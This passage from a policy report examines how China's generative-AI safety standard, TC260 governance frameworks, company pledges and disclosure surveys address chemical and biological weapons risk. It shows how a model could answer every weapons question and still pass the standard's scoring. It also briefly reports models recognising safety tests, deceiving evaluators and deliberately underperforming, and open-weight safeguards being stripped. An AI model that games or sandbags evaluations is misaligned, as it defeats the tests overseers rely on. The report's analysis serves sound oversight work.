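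The remaining possibility is the entry on danger to other people's physical or mental health. The wording fits, since these weapons are made to injure people. But the entry is listed among personal rights, next to likeness and reputation, which suggests that the drafters had harm to particular individuals in mind. The choice of entry also affects how much testing a provider has to do. Under national security, a provider needs at least 50 questions for the output test and 20 for the refusal test, compared with 20 and none under health.

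All five entries work best when the request is obviously malicious. A person trying to make a biological weapon would also need help with ordinary laboratory problems, and questions about those look much like a student's. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of such questions. A reviewer without training in biology would have no reason to mark the answers as illegal, and the standard doesn't require reviewers to have that training. It does require providers to write procedures for recognising each of the 31 risks, and it requires training for data labellers, mostly in the law, the labelling rules and the tools.

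The standard leaves providers plenty of room to add weapons questions. The output bank needs at least 2,000 questions, but the minimums for the 31 risks add up to only 1,130, so the provider chooses the subject of the other 870. The bank of questions that the model should refuse needs at least 500, of which the minimums cover 340. The standard also requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords but assigns only 2,500 of them to particular risks. A careful company could test hundreds of questions on pathogens and toxic chemicals, and some may do so.

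### How many harmful answers a model can give and still pass

The standard's main text sets the 90% pass mark. The bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference", so they are suggested methods, though providers have good reason to follow them when they file.

Suppose a provider puts all its weapons questions, and no others, under national security. It uses the smallest permitted question banks and samples, and assessors draw the questions at random. The model gives a harmful answer to every weapons question but makes no mistakes on any other subject.

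| | Output test | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the bank | 2,000 | 500 |
| Questions sampled | 1,000 | 300 |
| Pass mark | 90% clean | 95% refused |
| Failures allowed | 100 | 15 |
| Weapons questions in the bank | 50 | 20 |
| Failures expected | 25 | 12 |
| Chance of passing | 100% | About 95% |

The model can't fail the output test by failing only the 50 weapons questions. On average, half of them are in the sample, which produces 25 failures. Even if the assessors drew all 50, the model could fail another 50 questions and still pass. It would therefore pass even if it also failed every question in a second category of the same size. Its chances of passing fall to about even only when it fails all 200 questions in four such categories.

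The refusal test is more sensitive. Assessors draw 60% of the bank, so on average they would draw 12 of the 20 weapons questions. The model fails if they draw 16 or more, which happens about once in 20 attempts. This assumes the model makes no other mistakes. If it also wrongly answered five questions on other subjects, its chance of passing would drop to a little under 60%.

Real banks may be larger than the minimum, and weapons questions would then count for even less unless the provider added more of them. In an output bank of 10,000 questions with 50 on weapons, the expected number of failures falls from 25 to five. A provider would have to devote more than a tenth of the bank to weapons for the output test to be likely to catch a model that was unsafe only on that subject.

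This problem arises because the standard counts every failure equally, so an answer that insults accountants counts against the model as much as one that helps someone produce a nerve agent. Averaging makes some sense for common, moderate harms, where occasional failures may be tolerable, but much less for weapons, where a single helpful answer could do more damage than hundreds of insults. Anthropic has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so a model can't offset a worrying result there with good results on other tests.

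Assessors must run the output test in two ways, once with people judging the answers and once with keywords or classification models, and at least 90% of the answers must be clean each time. The second check may add little on biological and chemical weapons, because a classification model trained on examples of the 31 risks that included no weapons questions could easily mistake a fluent laboratory protocol for harmless science.

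The standard's written rules are stricter than its scoring. The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and it makes no allowance for occasional failures. Providers must also fix safety problems they find through monitoring. A company that saw its model answer 20 out of 20 weapons questions would therefore have to act, whatever the total score. Officials also run their own tests before they accept a filing, so they could reject a model that had passed the company's assessment. But these rules and tests can only catch the problem if someone asks the model weapons questions, which the standard doesn't ensure.

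### A safeguard test

The output and refusal tests both test safeguards. Assessors count harmful answers in the output test and refusals in the refusal test, and a refusal in the output test normally counts as harmless. A model that could outscore expert virologists but refuses to help therefore gets the same mark as one that refuses and knows no virology.

The standard includes no capability evaluation and does not measure uplift. It requires providers to take technical measures to improve the accuracy of answers, but it sets no score for accuracy and no limit on the knowledge a model may contain.

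The standard is limited even as a test of safeguards, because it does not require providers to disguise or reword their test questions, as people seeking forbidden answers often do. A company could add disguised questions to its question banks, as serious safety testers generally do, but it could also pass using only direct ones. Providers must monitor the running service for adversarial attacks, but they can meet that requirement with a detection system and logs.

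The standard also tests for excessive caution. Providers need a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer. Assessors sample at least 300 of these, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of the sample. Most of the required subjects concern China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and heroes. The list includes health but not biology or chemistry. A developer could therefore make its model very cautious about laboratory work without doing badly on this test, though students and scientists might stop using the model.

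A newer problem for safety tests of every kind is that a model may behave better when it notices a test, which could give it a misleadingly good score. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that the Singapore-based lab Neo Research had found a sharp rise in how often Chinese models recognise that they are being tested. Neo Research ran models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai through fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. The Chinese standard uses direct questions, which are very different from these scenarios, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to it. But a long series of unconnected questions about subversion, pornography and trade secrets is unlike a normal conversation, so a model might well recognise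 it as a test.

### The 2024 sentence on weapons

The earlier 2024 technical document did name these weapons. Its general provisions told providers to focus on security risks, such as people using generative AI to write malware or "create biological or chemical weapons". They also told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about systems that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

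TC260 attached no test to this sentence. It was in chapter 4, while the safety assessment had to cover chapters 5 to 8. The 2024 document had the same list of 31 risks, minimum bank sizes, and pass marks for answers and refusals as the current one. A provider could complete the assessment in 2024 without asking its model anything about a pathogen. But a safety team could cite the sentence when requesting time for such tests, and an official could cite it when asking a company what it had done.

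The sentence appeared in only one version. TC260's draft of October 2023 did not contain it, so the drafters added it before they released the final text on 29 February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), the first public draft of the national standard, was published on 17 May 2024 without it. The final version of the national standard, from April 2025, does not contain it either.

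The drafters do not seem to have explained the change in public. TC260's secretariat held an information session for companies on 28 April 2024, about three weeks before the draft came out. According to a summary by SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standards, the secretariat went through the most significant changes in the latest draft and encouraged companies to join pilot trials, in which they would assess themselves against it. The summary does not mention the weapons sentence.

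Any explanation is therefore a guess. The drafters may have narrowed the document to problems that services already had. The general provisions of 2024 referred to "long-term risks", whereas the overview in the May draft refers to issues that services "currently face", such as cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The sentence may also have suited a technical document better than a national standard, which normally consists of requirements that an assessor can check, because nobody could have checked whether a company had "focused" on weapons. Or the drafters may have thought that the subject belonged elsewhere, since TC260 covers misuse for weapons in its voluntary framework.

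Deliberate misuse was never the document's main concern, which may also matter. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" for the 2025 standard because they thought it mainly deals with accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less with deliberate abuse. In a note on the May 2024 draft, CSET described the draft's main purpose as preventing AI from generating content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. That description fits the first group of risks fairly well, but it fits the entries on privacy and trade secrets less well.

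The leading developers Alibaba (through its cloud company), Baidu, MiniMax and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) helped draft the 2024 technical document, so they almost certainly knew that it mentioned biological and chemical weapons. The listed drafters of the 2025 standard include Alibaba, Baidu, MiniMax and DeepSeek, but not Z.ai. Other AI developers that contributed to the 2025 standard included Huawei's cloud company, iFlytek, Ant Group, Kuaishou, ModelBest and 01.AI. ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot and StepFun are not on either list under their own names.

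The lists of names show that the tests come partly from the companies that have to pass them, though not who proposed what. This is common in technical standards everywhere because companies have much of the expertise, but it also gives them a chance to keep out expensive requirements. The weapons sentence cost them almost nothing, and there is no evidence that any of them objected to it.

### Changes announced since the standard took effect

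TC260 does not appear to have announced a revision of the 2025 standard, or stricter pass marks for its content tests, by early December 2026. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in 2026 that TC260 had set up a working group on AI safety (WG9). It suggested that one of the group's first tasks may be to update TC260's plan for future AI safety standards, which TC260 had not revised when it issued the second version of its governance framework in September 2025. The updated plan would be the first place to look for a standard on biological or chemical risk.

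Some testing outside the filing system has already moved in that direction. AI Safety in China also reported that in February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, added "frontier risks", meaning severe dangers from the most advanced models, to its safety benchmark. Providers do not have to pass that benchmark to complete a filing.

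A revision of the national standard would probably be slow. The authorities published the first public draft in May 2024 and the final text in April 2025, and the standard took effect in November 2025, about 18 months after the draft. AI Safety in China found that the final versions of this standard and two related ones kept most of the drafts' core provisions, but added detail and new sections on subjects such as synthetic training data and AI that runs on the user's device. At the same pace, a revision published in draft in early 2027 would take effect in the middle of 2028. TC260 can issue a technical document much faster. It finalized the 2024 one less than five months after releasing the public draft, and providers were soon using it in filings.

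The drafters could easily add biological and chemical weapons to the list as a 32nd risk. Providers would then have to ask their models about these weapons, which they don't have to do now. But if the new entry had 50 questions, like the entries around it, and no separate pass mark, a model could answer all 50 and still pass the output test.

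## Biological and chemical weapons in China's non-binding AI frameworks and pledges

TC260 left the sentence on biological and chemical weapons out of the national standard, but less than four months after the standard's first draft, it published a longer passage on the subject in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). The framework lists AI risks and suggests responses. TC260 has issued a new version every September since, and no version is binding. Several Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises about testing, at an international summit, through a Chinese industry body or on their own websites.

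### Version 1.0: help for non-experts

Version 1.0 covers weapons under the misuse of "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. TC260 is concerned that AI could greatly reduce the skills non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This risk is usually called uplift, though Version 1.0 does not use that term.

In version 1.0, TC260 advises developers to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training, remove features that people might abuse, and improve their tracing of what their systems are used for. However, none of the technical measures in that version is an uplift trial or a capability evaluation.

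The advice on training data is the most concrete of these, but it is hard to follow because TC260 doesn't define "sensitive". The term obviously covers instructions for producing a nerve agent and presumably excludes an introductory microbiology textbook, although someone trying to grow a pathogen would need much of what the textbook teaches. Tracing end use resembles export control, where sellers must check who the buyer is and what the goods are for. A company can make similar checks on accounts for its own chatbot, but not on copies of a model that others have downloaded.

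In Version 1.0, TC260 also recommends testing AI systems according to their level of risk and registering those whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, though it gives no figure. Such a rule would go well beyond the current filing rules and could cover a powerful model that a company used only internally, which the Interim Measures exempt.

### Version 2.0: knowledge already in the model

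TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe the framework's passage on weapons as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably involves dual-use knowledge.

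The passage concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge spreads to people who shouldn't have it, not that an AI system escapes human control, which is the usual meaning in AI safety. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a report for the state newspaper China Daily, TC260 gives two reasons why this could happen. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches documents or the web for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the user's question. TC260 warns that extremists or terrorists could exploit these abilities to design, make and use such weapons, weakening existing systems of control.

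The countermeasures in version 2.0 include the 2024 advice, in almost the same words, to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. That advice addresses only the first of TC260's two reasons, because a model trained without such data could still provide weapons information if connected to an archive of scientific papers. To deal with retrieval, a developer would also have to control what the model can look up or how it answers. Filtering the training data would still help somewhat, since a model trained on less virology would presumably make worse use of the papers it retrieved.

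Version 2.0 is also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open weights, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", and that defects in a base model can spread to everything people build on it. In response, it proposes more assessment of how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. This is a particularly weak answer for weapons, because it doesn't address people who deliberately retrain a model to remove its refusals.

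TC260 also added a recommendation to establish an "AI safety assessment system" and a way to grade risks by a system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it. It expanded the safety guidelines to more than 30 measures covering development, deployment, operation and use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives examples including keeping the ability to return to an earlier version of a model, checking outside tools for vulnerabilities and keeping logs. These practices are sensible, but none of them would show how much information about pathogens a model can provide.

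### Version 3.0: agents and cyberattacks

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual national cybersecurity week. The preface concentrates on systems that carry out tasks rather than answer questions. It describes automated cyberattacks, digital risks that spread into the physical world, and models that speed up their own improvement. The preface does not mention biological or chemical weapons, though the opening principles call for research into shared norms on "catastrophic risks" from AI.

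Official statements and press coverage do not make clear whether TC260 kept, changed or dropped the weapons passage from version 2.0. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 updated its classification of risks but names none of them, so the omission of weapons is little evidence that the passage was dropped. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, says version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks of the kind that American legislators discuss. Those would normally include biological weapons, but the commentary does not discuss them specifically.

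The day after the new framework's release, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. According to the financial news outlet Yicai, spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China attached great importance to all AI risks and cited the framework, without mentioning biology. The regulator seems to have been more direct. A few days before the release, AI Safety in China ran a briefing headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", where "AIxBio risks" means the risks of combining AI and biology.

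Other parts of version 3.0 are relevant to biological and chemical weapons, whether or not they mention them. TC260 acknowledges that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer can't then repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders have difficulty checking safety mechanisms designed by a single company. It describes models that deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities, including some that deliberately did worse once they recognised that they were being tested. If a model did this on a virology test, the result would understate its risk.

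The grading system comes closest to requiring a capability evaluation. As in version 2.0, it considers a system's level of intelligence, so someone has to judge how capable the system is. But general intelligence is a poor guide to a specific danger, because a model can be mediocre at most things and very good at planning experiments. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 sorts risks into five levels and leaves the detailed rules to each industry. That approach would suit risks particular to hospitals or banks better than a risk that comes from the model itself and could appear in any industry.

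Officials' accounts of testing under version 3.0 do not mention capability evaluations either. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), 李阳春 of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, with tests that change as the technology does. In the same report, 王志伟, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, lists regular professional testing of safety guardrails among the gaps that urgently need filling. By 王志伟's account, then, China still lacks enough routine testing even of safeguards, which its rules already emphasise. The guidelines for developers may go further than these short interviews, but nothing in the interviews suggests that the guidelines call for tests of biological or chemical capability.

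### How a voluntary framework can matter

A company that ignores the framework breaks no law, but it may still have reasons to follow it. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the text of a state television interview, the legal scholar 文禹衡 says version 3.0 is not mandatory but compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. 文禹衡 adds that companies following it voluntarily will earn more trust from their customers.

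Regulators could apply that standard during filing, for example, because a developer waiting for approval would probably answer an official who asked how it had kept weapons data out of training. It is not publicly known whether any official has asked.

The framework can also become the basis for standards. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards and rules much faster. There is some evidence for this. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework. By that October, the authorities had finalised some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. AI Safety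 in China reported that in April 2026 TC260 made grading AI applications a priority for the year, along with agents and guardrails.

Labelling, grading and agents have moved from the framework towards formal standards within months, but the passage on weapons has been in the framework since 2024 and has not led to a test. One reason may be that a grading standard needs only definitions, while a test of biological capability needs specialists and sensitive questions. The government's priorities probably matter too. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. They do not expect that to change, although they see the new attention to weapons as an attempt to prepare for larger risks.

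### The arms control white paper and the World Internet Conference

On 27 November 2025, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control. According to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China, the white paper describes the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent" and mentions a recent workshop on AI and chemical safety that China hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The white paper appears to be the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight this risk, according to the newsletter.

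The white paper's sections on biological and nuclear weapons do not mention dangers from AI. The newsletter suggests that the government wanted to publicise the workshop, since Chinese government bodies have discussed AI's biological and nuclear risks elsewhere. Beijing may instead worry more about chemistry than biology, but the newsletter's explanation is simpler. Either way, the white paper sets out China's position towards other states, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese developers test.

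The other document is a report from the World Internet Conference, an annual event organised by the CAC. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributions from about 40 experts. They cover the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for missiles, and make several proposals centred on the United Nations:

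- Governments would agree on which risks could threaten human survival, and jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive CBRN and missile-related fields.
- Countries would share evaluation tools and testing platforms so that they could warn one another early.
- In an emergency, agreed procedures could include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of a model.

The second proposal would matter most for testing. According to the report, only a small group of countries now takes part in cross-border evaluations of the most advanced models. With a shared platform, Chinese and foreign specialists could test the same model with the same biology questions, and their joint results would be harder to dismiss. But governments would have to trust one another with test questions that could reveal what each considers dangerous.

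AI Safety in China suggests that the experts' report could influence the CAC because the conference has close ties to the regulator. It also found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety. The experts were evidently more concerned about these risks than the politicians who spoke at the event.

### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Z.ai was the only signatory from mainland China at the time. The Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

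The pledge is demanding on paper. Signatories promise to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. The assessments should consider what a model can do and draw on internal and external evaluations. Each company also has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it will stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model if it can't. A company can't know whether its model has reached a capability threshold without measuring the capability, so the pledge is much closer to Anthropic's approach than to anything in the Chinese standard.

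But the pledge does not name biological or chemical weapons. Each company decides which severe risks to include and where to set the thresholds, so a signatory could in theory include only cyberattacks. Companies can also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Several Western companies did so, but none of the three Chinese signatories appears to have met the deadline. They may have had unpublished thresholds and tests by then, but without a published framework, outsiders can't tell which risks the three companies decided to cover or what result would make them hold back a model. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, so a company that misses a deadline risks only criticism.

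### The domestic commitments of December 2024

Seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai, so the pledge covered several leading developers that had not signed in Seoul.

The signatories promise to set up safety teams, test and red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety practices, and support research on the safety of advanced systems. The testing promise is the one relevant to biological and chemical weapons, but it is so loose that a company whose red team tested only for profanity could reasonably claim to have kept it. Unlike the Seoul pledge, the domestic one does not ask companies to set thresholds for severe risks, so no particular test result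 would oblige a signatory to delay a release.

It is hard to judge what the signatories have done since, because a company can be open about its safety practices in general without publishing results on any particular danger. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state-backed institute that added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in 2026, plays a central role in these corporate commitments, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. In November 2025, CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The newsletter called this surprising, since the institute's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of these risks. At the first plenary session on safety at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank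 warned about CBRN misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. Senior figures in the system clearly know about the problem, but the documents that companies might follow don't always address it.

CAICT's report prioritizes risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives loss of control over a future superhuman AI a medium-to-low priority because the harm would be enormous but is unlikely soon. The same reasoning could give biological weapons a low priority if officials believed that current models gave little help with them. Officials would need capability evaluations to know whether they were right.

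### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek made the most specific promise in December 2026, when it published a summary of its policy on "systemic risks". The summary lists chemical and biological risks as one of four main areas, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. As 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports, DeepSeek promises to evaluate what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well the protections work. Neither the 2025 standard nor the domestic commitments explicitly require the first of these, a capability evaluation.

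According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek sorts its own unreleased models into three levels. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the conditions for each:

| Level | Capability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish them |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict protections, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
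| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless a red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin |

A red-line analysis compares the risk remaining after all protections with the maximum risk DeepSeek is willing to accept. The test without guardrails at L2 is the most directly relevant to what people could do with a downloaded model.

The levels depend on how a model compares with other companies' models, not on whether it could help someone make a weapon. If the strongest open-weight model could already give an amateur serious help, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would still count as L1. A reasonable argument for this is that a weaker model adds little to what anyone can already download. But that argument assumes the comparison covers the right subjects, since a model can score below its rivals on general benchmarks and above them in virology. 凤凰网科技 describes the L3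 comparison as one with leading models "in the relevant field", so DeepSeek may well intend to compare models separately on chemistry and biology.

DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee to supervise the policy. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can suspend a release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. The policy requires DeepSeek to record the safety margin for an L3 model internally. If DeepSeek publishes no more than the policy requires, the release of the weights may be the only public sign that a model passed.

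## How often Chinese developers publish safety results

A company can comply with nearly all of these rules and promises without publishing any test results. In October 2026 the Californian technology research firm SemiAnalysis released a count of how often Chinese developers publish safety test results. It covers the nine companies in this report but includes safety tests of every kind, and the share that deals with biology or chemistry could be very small.

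### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express, which carried a Reuters story on the survey, gives the main results:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
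| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither a result nor complete silence | 13 | 1.5% |

The 13 models in the last row are those left after subtracting the other rows from the total. Reuters doesn't explain this group, but these models probably came with safety statements too general to count as results.

According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers recorded when each model first appeared in public, its licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about the model's safety. Either could concern harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's restrictions.

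General claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe did not count. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document on how its models work that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests. Arab 48 points out that such a description differs from a result that a reader can match to a particular release.

This standard is easy to meet. A single toxicity score would be enough, and so, apparently, would a sentence concluding that a model had not reached a company's danger threshold. Most of the subjects on the list are matters for safeguard tests. Only dangerous capabilities clearly call for a capability evaluation, and biology and chemistry are only part of that category. Reuters does not break the 31 results down by subject, so it is unclear from its figures how many concern biological or chemical weapons.

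Some of the 813 models without a disclosure may have been tested. SemiAnalysis limits its finding to the documents it examined, and Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, the French version of the Reuters story, likewise stresses that the survey measures disclosure, not internal testing. Because of the filing system, regulators almost certainly hold safety assessments for many of these models, though those assessments may or may not cover weapons.

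### How much the 3.6% figure depends on the method

Nine companies released 857 models in less than six years, an average of 95 each. Few of these were a company's best model. Developers usually release a model in several sizes, so people can run the small ones on a laptop or phone, and then add versions for programming, images or speech. Alibaba, for instance, released Qwen3 in eight sizes in April 2025.

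SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that published excellent tests of only the largest of its eight models would therefore have a disclosure rate of 12.5%.

Whether the rule is fair depends on the kind of test. Smaller versions of a model usually know less than the largest one, so a capability evaluation of the flagship gives a rough upper limit for the rest. A developer could reasonably decide that a model small enough for a phone doesn't need its own virology test. The main exception is a version with extra training in science, which might do better than the flagship on the relevant questions. For safeguard tests, a good refusal score for the flagship is weak evidence about a smaller model, which may have had different refusal training or be easier to trick. SemiAnalysis was therefore right to ask for a separate result for these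 tests.

The count also includes models for which testing for weapons risk would make little sense, such as speech recognition systems, and models from 2021 and 2022, before any developer routinely published tests for dangerous capabilities. Removing the 116 research models would hardly change the result. Even if all 31 results belonged to the 741 models intended for products, the share would rise only to 4.2%.

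Excluding minor versions could raise the disclosure rate a great deal. If one release in ten was a company's main model at the time, or about 86 in all, and every published result belonged to one of these, the rate would be 36%. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is generous, but if they held, the headline figure would understate disclosure for main models by a factor of ten. Even then, nearly two thirds of the main models would have no published result, and only about 10% would have had one by launch.

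Late publication is a separate problem that affects 22 of the 31 models. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 in January 2025 and published safety results for it with a journal article that September. A company may have finished its tests before launch and taken months to write them up, but people deciding whether to use a new model can't take unpublished results into account. If the model has open weights, a bad result published months after release also comes too late to withdraw the model.

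SemiAnalysis warns against ranking companies on safety by their shares, because companies name and divide up their versions differently. A developer that releases one large model a year would need only one report to reach 100%, while a developer with 100 small releases would need 100 reports.

The same difficulty applies to comparisons between countries. Reuters gives no equivalent figure for American developers, but notes that the leading ones, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have released safety documents with some of their most important models. Those companies also have minor releases, such as OpenAI's transcription models and Google DeepMind's small open-weight models, and a survey that counted each of these separately would probably find some without safety documents. The American figure would very likely be higher than 3.6%, but nobody can say by how much without doing the same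 count.

### The finding on frontier models

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding avoids most of the problems above because it leaves out small and specialised models.

The word "spanning" means that a developer would have to publish tests in all three areas to be an exception. A company that had published a thorough biology test but nothing on loss of control would still fit the finding. The table shows how SemiAnalysis would presumably treat some possible disclosures.

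| What a developer publishes about a frontier text model | Counts as a published result | Would be an exception to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that specialists red-teamed it | No | No |
| The share of harmful requests it refused | Yes | No |
| Its score on a virology benchmark | Yes | No |
| Its scores on tests of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control | Yes | Yes |

The finding is therefore good evidence that no Chinese company had published a broad set of results comparable to Anthropic's system card by mid-September 2026. It is much weaker evidence about biology alone, and it doesn't mention chemistry. A reader has to check a company's own documents to find out whether it has published even one biological test.

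The finding also covers only what developers publish, so it can't show how safe their models are. A developer could publish alarming results from all three tests, release the model anyway, and still be the exception.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of powerful AI, takes a broader approach. It is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. For its AI Safety Index, an independent panel of experts grades companies from A to F based on evidence the institute has collected.

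The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) covers six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute also sends companies a questionnaire, which in that edition included six questions on external safety testing before deployment and three on models that companies use internally. So a company can get credit for a practice it has never described publicly, which was impossible in the SemiAnalysis survey.

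The institute had graded Z.ai since its first index in December 2024 and DeepSeek since the summer 2025 edition, while Alibaba's cloud company was new in December 2025. The overall grades in the last two editions of 2025 were:

| Company | Summer 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
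| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− |

All three Chinese companies did badly, as did Meta and xAI. The large gap was between the top three companies and everyone else, so nationality alone does not explain the results well. Epoch AI's review showed a similar pattern, with xAI and the French developer Mistral in the same position as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the top three were furthest ahead in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Risk assessment, the area most relevant to weapons, covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard testers tried to bring those capabilities out, uplift trials with people, and outside review. In the summer 2025 edition, the institute had found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

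In December, the panel gave the Chinese companies fairly basic advice. It recommended that DeepSeek publish a safety framework and a process for assessing risk, including system cards and basic evaluations of its models. It credited Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their safety findings without censorship, but wanted the company to publish its full safety framework.

It is hard to tell how much the two Chinese companies improved between the editions. Both rose from an F to a D within about five months, but the institute had revised some of its indicators in the meantime. Z.ai had also received a D in the first edition, so it only regained its earlier grade. The overall grade combines six areas, so a company can raise it by adopting a whistleblower policy without testing anything.

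When the institute published the summer 2025 edition, it advised caution about the Chinese grades. It noted that the index rewards self-regulation and information sharing, which are less established customs among Chinese companies, and that these companies have less need for voluntary rules because China already regulates AI by law. This is a fair defence on subjects that Chinese law covers in detail, such as prohibited content and the labelling of AI-generated material. It is much less convincing on biological and chemical weapons, because neither the Interim Measures nor the 2025 standard explicitly requires a test for them, so voluntary testing may be the only testing that Chinese companies do.

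The grades also don't independently confirm the SemiAnalysis survey, because both largely reflect what companies publish. The panel relied heavily on public documents, so a company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing and ignores the questionnaire would get a low mark for risk assessment.

High marks in the index don't mean a company's tests settle the question either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits OpenAI with strong external testing and a comparatively broad risk assessment, and Anthropic with solid evaluations of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. But the institute also advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Anthropic's September 2026 system card still defines its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in words.

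### What a useful report on chemical and biological tests contains

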